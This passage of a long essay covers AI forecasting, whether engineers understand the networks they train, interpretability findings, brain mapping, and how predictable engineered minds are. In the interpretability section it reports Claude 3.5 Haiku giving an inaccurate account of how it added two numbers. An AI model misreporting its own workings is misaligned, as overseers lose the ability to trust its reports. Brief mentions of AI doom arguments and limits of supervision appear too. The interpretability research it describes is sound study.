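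In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up but that the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He relied partly on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate gives about a 600-fold increase and the observed rate about a 140,000-fold increase. *Takeoff speeds update* reports a wider gap for Davidson's original model, about 2.5-fold expected against 12-fold observed.

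Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of programs that classify photographs. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that efficiency would grow more slowly for transformative AI, by only about 30 per cent a year, because researchers cannot directly practise on a system that doesn't exist yet. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which put the halving time at six to eight months, equivalent to efficiency growth of roughly 200 to 300 per cent a year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

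Alexander finds the story encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two numbers would have made the forecast look prescient. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees. A chain of rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, and the answer from five such guesses will typically be off by a factor of less than five. The essay argues that this fails when some of the quantities have no known connection with the answer, and that averaging several anchors hides the problem. It sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who rejected the bio anchors method from the start and expected new ideas to make such calculations useless.

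They also disagree about whether any new idea of that size has appeared. Starting in 2024, companies got better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. The essay counts this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain the error, and that the steady growth of computing and efficiency has mattered much more.

Alexander's judgment that the 2050s are too late is provisional. Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, has not yet arrived, so he is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts. But her growth rates describe years that have already passed, so her error there is clear.

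She still finds her own forecasts too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that the predictions she made on 14 January about software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative", with ten months of the year left.

### What the experts expect

Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, that was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. In a later AI Impacts survey, the median for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2042.

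The respondents' date moved by 13 years in one year, which suggests that they did not have firm reasons for the first date. Sarma and colleagues add that wording the same definition differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than any particular date.

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check against events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median forecast for a fifth, Cybench, which tests computer security skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and some had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

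Other forecasters now start from what models can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks at the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. It tries to predict when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

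### Did the evolutionary argument ever support a date?

None of these forecasts depends much on how long evolution took. Moravec started from the retina, Cotra mainly from neural networks, and the AI Futures Project from programming tasks. Alexander points out that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing the extreme anchors, including evolution, barely changes her date.

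Evolution could supply at most a rough upper limit on the computation needed. Cotra used it in much this way, saying that about as much computation as evolution used, or less, would very likely be enough. But the limit holds only if human intelligence didn't need extraordinary luck, and turning it into a date also requires a forecast of how fast computers will improve. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected to Cotra's whole model on the grounds that if computers keep getting faster indefinitely, they will one day be fast enough for almost anything, including a simulation of evolution.

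The argument is of little use for predicting timing, even with Shulman and Bostrom's own numbers. In 2012 the fastest computer was 21 orders of magnitude short of the 10³⁷ FLOP per second in their simple case. At 6.7 years for each order of magnitude, computers would reach it in about 2153. If engineers could save 5 orders of magnitude by searching more cleverly than nature, the date would be 2119. A saving of 10 orders would make it 2086, and a saving of 25 would make it 1985, when nobody knew how to do it. Shulman and Bostrom could not say which saving was most likely. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, all these dates would be about 40 years later.

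## Does building a mind mean understanding it?

People usually expect the maker of a thing to know how it works. Wilczek relied on this expectation when he listed the advantages of artificial intelligence and said that machines' "architecture is known because they were built". People, he said, walk and learn languages without knowing how they do it. If he is right, an engineered mind should be much easier to understand than an evolved one.

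Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, made this expectation a philosophical principle in 1710. He held that the true (*verum* in Latin) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable, so people can know the truth about what they make. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains, he reasoned that the maker of a thing is its cause, and that someone who knows the cause can know the thing. On this view, only God can know nature, because God made it, but people can know the laws and customs they made. *The New Science of Giambattista Vico* adds that Vico explained mathematical knowledge in the same way, since people created mathematics. It also traces the idea that only a creator can fully understand a thing back to St Augustine.

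The principle suits a clock better than it suits Vico's own example of human society. A clockmaker chooses every wheel for a reason, but Vico thought that past lawmakers mostly did what was useful at the time and served God's larger plan without knowing it. So he must have meant that people can come to understand a human creation by studying it, not that makers automatically understand what they make. He also didn't give up on the study of nature. According to Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, the treatise of 1710 was meant to serve experimental physics. That makes sense if a scientist who can produce an effect at will has some of the maker's knowledge.

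Engineers have usually understood what they built because they avoided building anything they could not understand. An engineer starts with the behaviour she wants and looks for a design that will produce it. Wolfram Science, a website about the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work, points out that she can do this reliably only with systems whose behaviour she can foresee, a restriction that does not apply to nature.

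### Makers that understand nothing

In 1868 MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory allowed something to make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was an excellent summary of the theory and that MacKenzie's only mistake was to find it absurd (*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, 2009).

One of Dennett's examples is the larva of the caddis fly, which builds a sieve to catch food in water. The sieve is much like a lobster trap, and both designs have good reasons behind them. People who make lobster traps have thought about most of those reasons and explained them to each other. Nobody thought of the reasons for the sieve, because the larva doesn't know them and natural selection is a process without a mind. Dennett calls reasons like these, which nobody had in mind, "free-floating rationales", and biologists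 can still discover them afterwards.

Dennett finds a similar idea in Turing's work on computation. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work by following very simple steps, without knowing what arithmetic is. In a later essay, which Durusau quotes on his blog, Dennett wrote that Darwin and Turing had both discovered "competence without comprehension".

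He called the two ideas "sibling species" in *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), but in Darwin's case the maker lacks understanding, whereas in Turing's the machine does. The machine's designer may understand arithmetic perfectly well, so a pocket calculator is no objection to Vico. A machine that people had built without understanding how it worked would be.

Turing expected people to build learning machines that they didn't fully understand. In his 1950 paper he wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict some of its behaviour. He thought this would be most true late in the education of a machine whose basic design was well tested. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which a programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Early in the paper,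 he also said that his definition of a machine should allow for one that works even though its builders can't satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods.

He also considered a puzzle about learning machines. A machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, so how can learning change them? He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that change are more modest and only temporarily valid. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the fixed rules are the arithmetic that each layer performs and the formula for adjusting the weights. Engineers wrote these rules and understand them, but that doesn't tell them what the network has learned, just as knowing the Constitution doesn't tell someone what the current tax laws are.

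### How little can a builder know?

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) asked whether anyone could build intelligence without first understanding it. His first example was the snowflake, whose symmetrical shape follows from simple rules about how water molecules interact, although the connection is far from obvious. If intelligence came from neurons in the same way, a builder could connect enough artificial neurons and wait for them to start thinking. Hillis found this idea seductive but impractical, because it doesn't tell the builder how to connect the neurons or explain why the result would think.

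He then asked what a builder would need to know at a minimum. One requirement was the amount of storage. In experiments, people memorise random syllables at well under 100 bits per second. At 100 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person who never forgot anything would have stored less than 50 billion bits by the age of twenty. Real rates of learning seem to be much lower, so Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of 100. (GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits if each is stored in 16 bits, which is far above his range.)

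Hillis also thought the builder would need to understand some principles, but perhaps not many. Programmers can simulate a flowing liquid with particles that all have the same mass and speed, move on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, yet the simulation produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence. Its designers didn't have to solve the equations of fluid flow, but they were physicists who knew enough about fluids to tell which features of real molecules they had to keep, such as the conservation of energy.

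His other example came from his own work, in which he used a genetic algorithm to breed programs that sort numbers. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient programs. He wrote, "I do not understand in detail how they were produced or how they work." He didn't need that understanding to get working programs, but if the experiment had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

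Hillis guessed that builders would be just as ignorant about an intelligence they produced in a similar way. He also expected that they would have to teach it human knowledge, much as one teaches a child. Engineers later did something like this when they trained language models on human text.

### Is intelligence too complicated to understand?

George Dyson, a historian of technology, thinks this ignorance is unavoidable. He proposes as a law of artificial intelligence that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand (Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*). But he argues that people can build things they don't understand. He therefore disagrees with people who find the law reassuring because they assume that nobody can build a superhuman machine before somebody understands intelligence. He concludes that no amount of supervision by programmers could prove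 that an intelligent machine is good.

He places his law beside two older ones. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's law is that an effective control system must be as complex as what it controls. The mathematician John von Neumann's is that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. Even if von Neumann was right, and no complete description of a mind can be simpler than the mind, that wouldn't rule out understanding one, because understanding rarely requires a complete description. A meteorologist can explain why hurricanes weaken over land without following each molecule of air. Understanding can also be divided among many people. Probably no single person knows how every part of an airliner works, but the people who build it collectively do.

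Dyson's law also conflicts with the history of science, in which simple ideas have often explained things that looked hopelessly complicated. LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* gives the example of astronomy. The Sun, Moon, planets and comets seem to behave very differently, but Newton explained their motions with a few laws. The text calls a simple algorithm for intelligence a bold idea, and argues only against dismissing it too quickly.

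Both sides could be partly right, because the way a mind learns may be much simpler than what it has learned. The method for training a neural network can be written in a few lines of mathematics, but the weights of a large network would fill a library if printed. The third law could therefore be true of the weights, for practical purposes, even if it is false of the training method.

### Building as a way to understand

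The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that building things is one of the best ways to understand them. In *Vehicles* (1984) he described a series of imaginary machines. An early one has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each back wheel. Let L and R be the brightness at the left and right sensors. If each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, then

left wheel speed = kR and right wheel speed = kL,

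where k is a constant. When there is a lamp on the left, L is larger than R, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It also speeds up as it gets closer, and someone watching might think it was attacking.

The person who wired the vehicle knows it has only two wires, but an observer has to guess, and Braitenberg thought observers tend to guess something too complicated. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), an exercise for students, quotes his claim that it is impossible in theory to work out a hidden mechanism from behaviour alone, because many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. The students had to show a group of light-seeking robots to three observers and record whether the observers imagined more elaborate machinery than the robots contained.

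Braitenberg called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to course notes from Sarah Lawrence College. In a review of the book, Shalizi concludes that if inventing a mechanism is easier than finding out how nature does the same job, nature's mechanism may be less complicated than it looks.

A study of crickets supports him. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song, and changing the song's rhythm can stop her. Researchers had usually assumed that she needs one mechanism to locate the song and another to analyse it. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson et al., 2010) describes a robot that Barbara Webb and her colleagues built with only four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for turning. The robot found the song and behaved as though it were also analysing it, although it had no separate mechanism for analysis.

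Someone who writes a program can understand it far better than someone who sees only its answers, even when the program is small. Turing wrote one for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He could predict its answers because he had written it, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from them to predict the next one.

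These builders understood their machines because they had chosen how the parts were connected. Braitenberg wrote that his vehicles contain nothing "that we have not put there ourselves". Engineers cannot say this about a neural network, because its weights come from training. Once it works, they have to analyse it much as a biologist analyses an animal.

### Grown, not designed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such systems as grown. The book argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they say researchers originally hoped to find the principles of intelligence and build from them, as aeronautical engineers study which shapes make good wings. That approach made slow progress, and computers then became powerful enough to produce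 capable systems by training, "without any human needing to understand the cognitions that grow inside".

This part of their argument is not very controversial. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes the passage and rejects their prediction of disaster, but accepts that engineers grow these systems. Lawfare's discussion of the book also uses the phrase "grown, not crafted".

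The comparison with growing has limits. A gardener who plants an acorn gets an oak because the acorn already contains instructions that evolution produced. A network starts with no such instructions, so its abilities come from the layout, the data and the measure of error that engineers chose. Engineers therefore have much more influence over the result than a gardener does, even if they cannot foresee how the network will achieve it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares also call the work closer to alchemy than to science. The description fits the trial and error involved, but engineers know every law that governs a neural network because they wrote the program that runs it, whereas alchemists didn't know the laws that governed their metals.

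Dawson and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, on three requirements for explaining a mind made of simple parts. We must know how each part works, how it interacts with the parts connected to it, and how these interactions together produce the behavior of the whole system. Engineers can meet the first two requirements completely for a trained neural network. Each unit adds up numbers and applies a simple function to the total, and the weights record exactly how strongly each unit affects the next.

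The builders usually don't know how the interactions combine. They can look up any of GPT-3's weights, but reading them all at one per second would take about 5,500 years and still wouldn't explain why the model answers a question as it does. They may not even know whether the model solves a type of problem by a general method or has memorised many examples.

### Opening the box

Although engineers don't automatically understand a network, they can experiment on it in ways that neuroscientists can only wish for.

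| | Trained network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Every unit, at every step | A small share of the neurons, with noise |
| Copying | Any number of exact copies | Impossible |
| Repeating an experiment | From exactly the same state | The animal has changed since the last trial |
| Removing a part | Any part, and it can go back | Some cells or regions, often with permanent damage |
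| Studying its development | Saved copies from any stage of training | Different animals at different ages |

Only people who have the weights can do all this, and companies often keep the weights of their best models secret. Even complete access may not be enough, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, a chip that powered the Apple I and early video game consoles. Engineers already understood how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could check whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal it.

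They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, which enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs, and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential for only one game. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need and another did not. No transistor is specific to a game, but a neuroscientist who got such a result from a brain might conclude that some of its cells were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

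Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though they had no special role in producing it. An analysis of the whole chip's activity picked out its internal clock signal but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every transistor, so more data would not have helped.

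A brain is not much like a 1970s microprocessor, and a method that fails on one might work on the other. The study's lesson is still relevant to neural networks, because people can make the same mistakes with them. If deleting a unit stops a model from producing French, that unit isn't necessarily what stores what the model learned about French. The engineers who designed the 6502 understood it in terms of the registers and adding circuits they had planned. A trained network has no such plan, so researchers have to find out which larger parts it has, if any.

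### What researchers have found inside networks

They have succeeded completely, or nearly so, with some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one to do addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the answer starts again from zero after 112. They then worked out how it did so. The network turns each number into a set of angles and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

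cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

To add two numbers a and b, the network computes a score for each possible answer c. The score is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few values of w. Each w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, so a total of 113 gives the same angle as 0. The cosines reach their maximum together only when c is the correct answer. When the team removed the parts of the network's activity that fitted this explanation, the network could no longer do the task.

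Nobody had taught the network trigonometry. Its weights looked like a meaningless table of numbers, but there was a short explanation of what they did. This is a point in favour of Shalizi's optimism, although a network that does only one kind of sum isn't intelligent enough to refute Dyson.

Large language models are much harder, partly because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. The same one might be active for Korean text, for citations and for HTTP requests. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, therefore look for patterns of activity across many units. In the simplest version of the method, x is a list of the activities of all the units in one layer. A second network learns to approximate x as a sum,

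x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. There may be millions of features. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the f's, so that only a few features are present at a time. Many of the resulting features have an obvious meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code.

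*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, used an extended version of this method to trace how features affect each other in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features and drew diagrams of which features had contributed to a particular answer.

When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then helped to produce "Austin". To test this explanation, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line, so it was planning ahead. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to get the last digit exactly.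 Yet when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, so its account of its own workings was not reliable.

The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that most of the examples they published were successes. Even in the successful cases, the diagrams captured only a fraction of what the model had done. Understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. The diagrams also describe the substitute, which may work differently from the original. In a companion paper on the method, the largest substitute for a smaller model matched the original's next token only about half the time.

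For some of the model's answers, the researchers could say which internal steps mattered and prove it by changing those steps. But the figure of a quarter doesn't mean that people understand a quarter of the model, because the researchers chose the prompts and explained each success only in part.

Later in 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how the same model predicts where to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the line contains, although it receives text only as tokens. The researchers found features that were each active over a certain range of positions in the line, much like the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Because of such similarities, studying one kind of mind can suggest what to look for in the other.

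### What a map of the brain tells us

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the way all its neurons fire. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a team of more than 150 scientists, published something close to that in *Nature*.

Researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the part of its brain that handles vision. Then they cut a cubic millimetre of that region into more than 25,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and used software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The resulting map contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The software made mistakes, and people had fully corrected only a small share of the neurons by the time of publication.

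The team has already learned from the map that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect with each other, even when they are in different visual areas. To measure the responses, the team trained an artificial neural network to predict how each neuron would react to any video. They could then run experiments on this "digital twin" that would have taken far too long with a living mouse. Copying part of the brain's behaviour into an artificial network made the brain easier to study, although Anthropic's researchers find such networks hard to understand.

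A cubic millimetre is about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a human's. The map also leaves out much of what determines how the tissue works. It shows the position and size of each synapse, but size is only a rough guide to how strongly a synapse acts, and the map doesn't show the many chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. For an artificial network, the file used to run the model contains the equivalent information, exact and complete.

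Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986. Decades of work with the map have explained some of the worm's reflexes, but not its whole behaviour. In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The fly map will be a good test of whether the worm is an unusually hard case or whether wiring maps explain little without a great deal of other information.

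### Which is harder to understand?

The human brain is much harder to understand as a mechanism today than an artificial network is. Engineers already meet Minsky's first two requirements for understanding a network. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons but still argue about which details matter, and they have no wiring map of a human brain. Neither group can yet explain how the parts of a large system combine to produce intelligent behaviour. But researchers who study artificial networks can test an explanation in an afternoon by changing the features it involves and rerunning the model.

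Engineers can experiment on a network more easily than neuroscientists can on a brain, but companies replace their models every few months, and an explanation of one may not apply to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Anthropic's researchers published their account of it. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, so what neuroscientists learn about them stays useful. A full explanation of a large model may also exist but be far too long for anyone to read. Dyson would then be right in practice, even though every step in the explanation was simple.

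Vico's principle holds in a weaker form. Building a network gives engineers the means to investigate how it works, though they don't understand it just because they built it.

In another sense, people are much easier to understand than networks. If a man runs for a bus, we know why, though we know nothing about his neurons. We understand him through his reasons, which we recognise because we have similar ones. Vico thought this was how historians could understand people who had died long ago. Language models learned from the writing of such people, so we may be inclined to explain the models' behaviour through reasons too. Researchers can sometimes check such an explanation by examining the network's internals, as they did when the model claimed to have carried the 1.

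## Are engineered minds harder to predict than evolved ones?

Knowing that a man is running to catch a bus also helps us predict what he will do. We expect him to wave at the driver because we would. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people mostly predict each other this way. On their view, you imagine yourself in the other person's situation and see what you would think or do, so you don't need a theory of psychology.

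Alvin Goldman, who later defended the same view, pointed to an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two men who get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was late and left five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man was more upset, and 96 per cent chose the second. They probably just imagined missing each plane, since they are unlikely to have all known a law about missed flights.

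We can predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place because their minds are similar to ours. LessWrong's *Mind design space* lists things we can safely assume about a stranger, such as that she feels happiness and anger, can see and hear, and speaks a language. These traits come from pressures on our common ancestors. An engineered mind doesn't have those ancestors, so we can't assume it shares these traits, and imagining ourselves in its place may give the wrong answer.

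### The space of possible minds

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The space of possible minds is the range of all minds that could exist, including human ones. Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's view that no single boundary separates things with minds from things without them. Sloman expected many smaller divisions, and wanted researchers to describe each system by what it can and can't do, starting with devices as simple as thermostats. He proposed a way to classify minds but did not argue that unfamiliar ones would be unpredictable.

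*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that people might build. In an earlier essay, *Conscious exotica* (RealClearBooks), Shanahan writes that such creatures belong in this space even if we are alone in the universe. The title refers to beings that are conscious but very unlike us. Shanahan (2024) warns that the less human-like a being is, the harder it is to say whether it is conscious. Prediction is a separate problem, because a beekeeper can predict her bees' behavior quite well without knowing whether they feel anything.

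In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the map of possible minds to make an argument about prediction, describing humanity as a tiny dot in the space of mind designs. Members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in design, because the genes of any two parents have to work together in their child, but engineers don't have this restriction. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions a trillion bits long, so a claim about every mind that could be described this way has an enormous number of chances to be false. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

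Yudkowsky also thought that we give human traits too much weight because our experience of minds is so narrow. He described a man who put his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expects aliens to have a sense of humour makes a similar mistake, treating a very small part of the space of possible minds as if it were half of it.

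But the number of possible minds doesn't tell us which ones engineers will build. If P(m) is the probability that they build the mind m, the probability that their machine has some trait is

the sum of P(m) over every m that has the trait.

The chance that an engineered mind has a given trait equals the trait's share of the space of possible minds only if every mind is equally likely. People write books for readers, so nearly all the books in a shop are readable even though nearly all possible sequences of a million letters are gibberish. Engineers also choose their designs and data for particular purposes. Yudkowsky's argument shows that we need a reason to expect a human trait in a machine, but it doesn't rule out our having one.

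### Forecasting brains before they had done much

Yudkowsky gave another reason for caution in "Surprised by Brains", an essay from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI could improve itself (reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). In the essay, two observers have watched evolution for billions of years, and early humans have just begun to talk. One observer, Believer, thinks that brains will one day design complicated machines in mere centuries. The other, Skeptic, replies that good designs take millions of years and millions of real trials. He asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, and he expects chimpanzees to do 95 per cent as well as humans because they share about that much of our genome.

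When Skeptic asks for one thing that would make brains so fast, Believer says "abstraction" but can't explain it. His boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. People have already designed far more complicated machines in less time, only about 5,000 years after the invention of writing. Even Believer, the optimist, is much too cautious, because he can infer little about the next kind of designer from his experience of the last one.

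The story is a good warning against assuming that new minds will work at the pace of old ones, but it is weak evidence because Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing how human history turned out. Someone could write an equally persuasive dialogue about an invention that failed, with Skeptic proved right.

Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Useful genes can't cross between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the changes that improved human brains. Among humans, new ideas spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far ahead the first inventor can get. He asked why improvements in AI would not spread the same way. Yudkowsky replied that people can't install a better brain algorithm in their own heads.

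They also disagreed about whether existing knowledge applies to engineered minds. Economists usually assume that people are selfish, have stable desires and make no mental mistakes. Hanson remarked that, roughly speaking, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He thought economists already understood how such agents cooperate and fight. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would be more like economic agents than people are, but objected that the models left out minds that enlarge and redesign themselves. Hanson answered that economists could treat parts of minds as products, which companies improve and sell like any others.

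Economic models may predict wages and prices in a world full of machines without predicting what a particular machine will do. They also take the agents' goals as given. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but she can confidently predict that she will lose, only because she knows the program is designed to win.

Hanson saw a mind as a design filled with a lot of accumulated content, and expected people to make AIs by moving existing content into new designs. Yudkowsky thought that changes to the design would matter most. Language models are closer to Hanson's picture in this respect, because their design is new but most of their content comes from people.

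### Minds made from human writing

Wilczek argues that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they came about. If so, it matters that engineers train language models on human culture. A model trained on many descriptions of people missing planes may answer Kahneman and Tversky's question about missed flights as most people do, even though it has no experience of missing one.

In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives both sides of the case. He describes animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible minds. Evolution shaped animals through danger, reproduction and life in groups, whereas companies train language models to imitate text, then reward them for solving problems, and increasingly keep the versions that users like. He calls these models our first contact with intelligence that is not animal, but finds the contact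 confusing because the models are rooted in human writing. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that engineers are building "ghosts or spirits", because they train models to imitate people rather than evolving them.

Karpathy also suggests why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at any of its essential tasks may die, so evolution favours all-round competence, but nothing comparable happens to a model that can't count the r's in "strawberry". The model's mistake is hard to anticipate because a person who can solve hard equations can nearly always count letters too.

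Another reply is that engineered minds may all turn out rather alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, their internal representations, the lists of numbers they compute from inputs, converge. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. On their account, pictures and text are both shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either come to represent that world.

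To test this, they gave pictures to one network, f, and the captions to another, g. For each item x they found the k items whose representations were closest to that of x in each network, and measured the overlap,

|N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / k,

where N_f(x) and N_g(x) are the two sets of neighbours. They used about 1,000 items and ten neighbours, so unrelated networks would score about 0.01 and networks with identical neighbours would score 1. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether to call this strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

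Later tests partly support the idea that different networks come to represent things in similar ways. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched pairs of examples to learn from, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same items close together.

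Similar representations would make machines easier to predict from one another, but they don't guarantee similar behaviour. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied behaviour more directly by comparing the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. So today's models vary much less than Yudkowsky's map allows. But they learn from much the same text, and machines trained in some other way might be far less alike.

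### What people expect of a language model

When a colleague answers a question about university physics correctly, we assume she can also do school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested whether such inferences work for language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, law and literature and included puzzles chosen because models found them hard.

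Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, since an answer about Japanese literature is little evidence of how someone would answer a question about algebra. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. People generalised consistently enough that a fairly small language model from 2018 could learn to predict when they would change their estimates, and it did so better than larger and newer models.

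Vafa and colleagues then examined how well each model would do if people used it wherever they expected it to succeed. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but the trend reversed when mistakes did a lot of harm, and GPT-4 could do worse than less capable models. A short exchange with the most capable models made people too confident about what else the models could do.

They use two imaginary models to explain how a better model can give worse results. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, but the second can also do multivariable calculus, though, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus will probably also trust it with the single-variable questions it can't answer.

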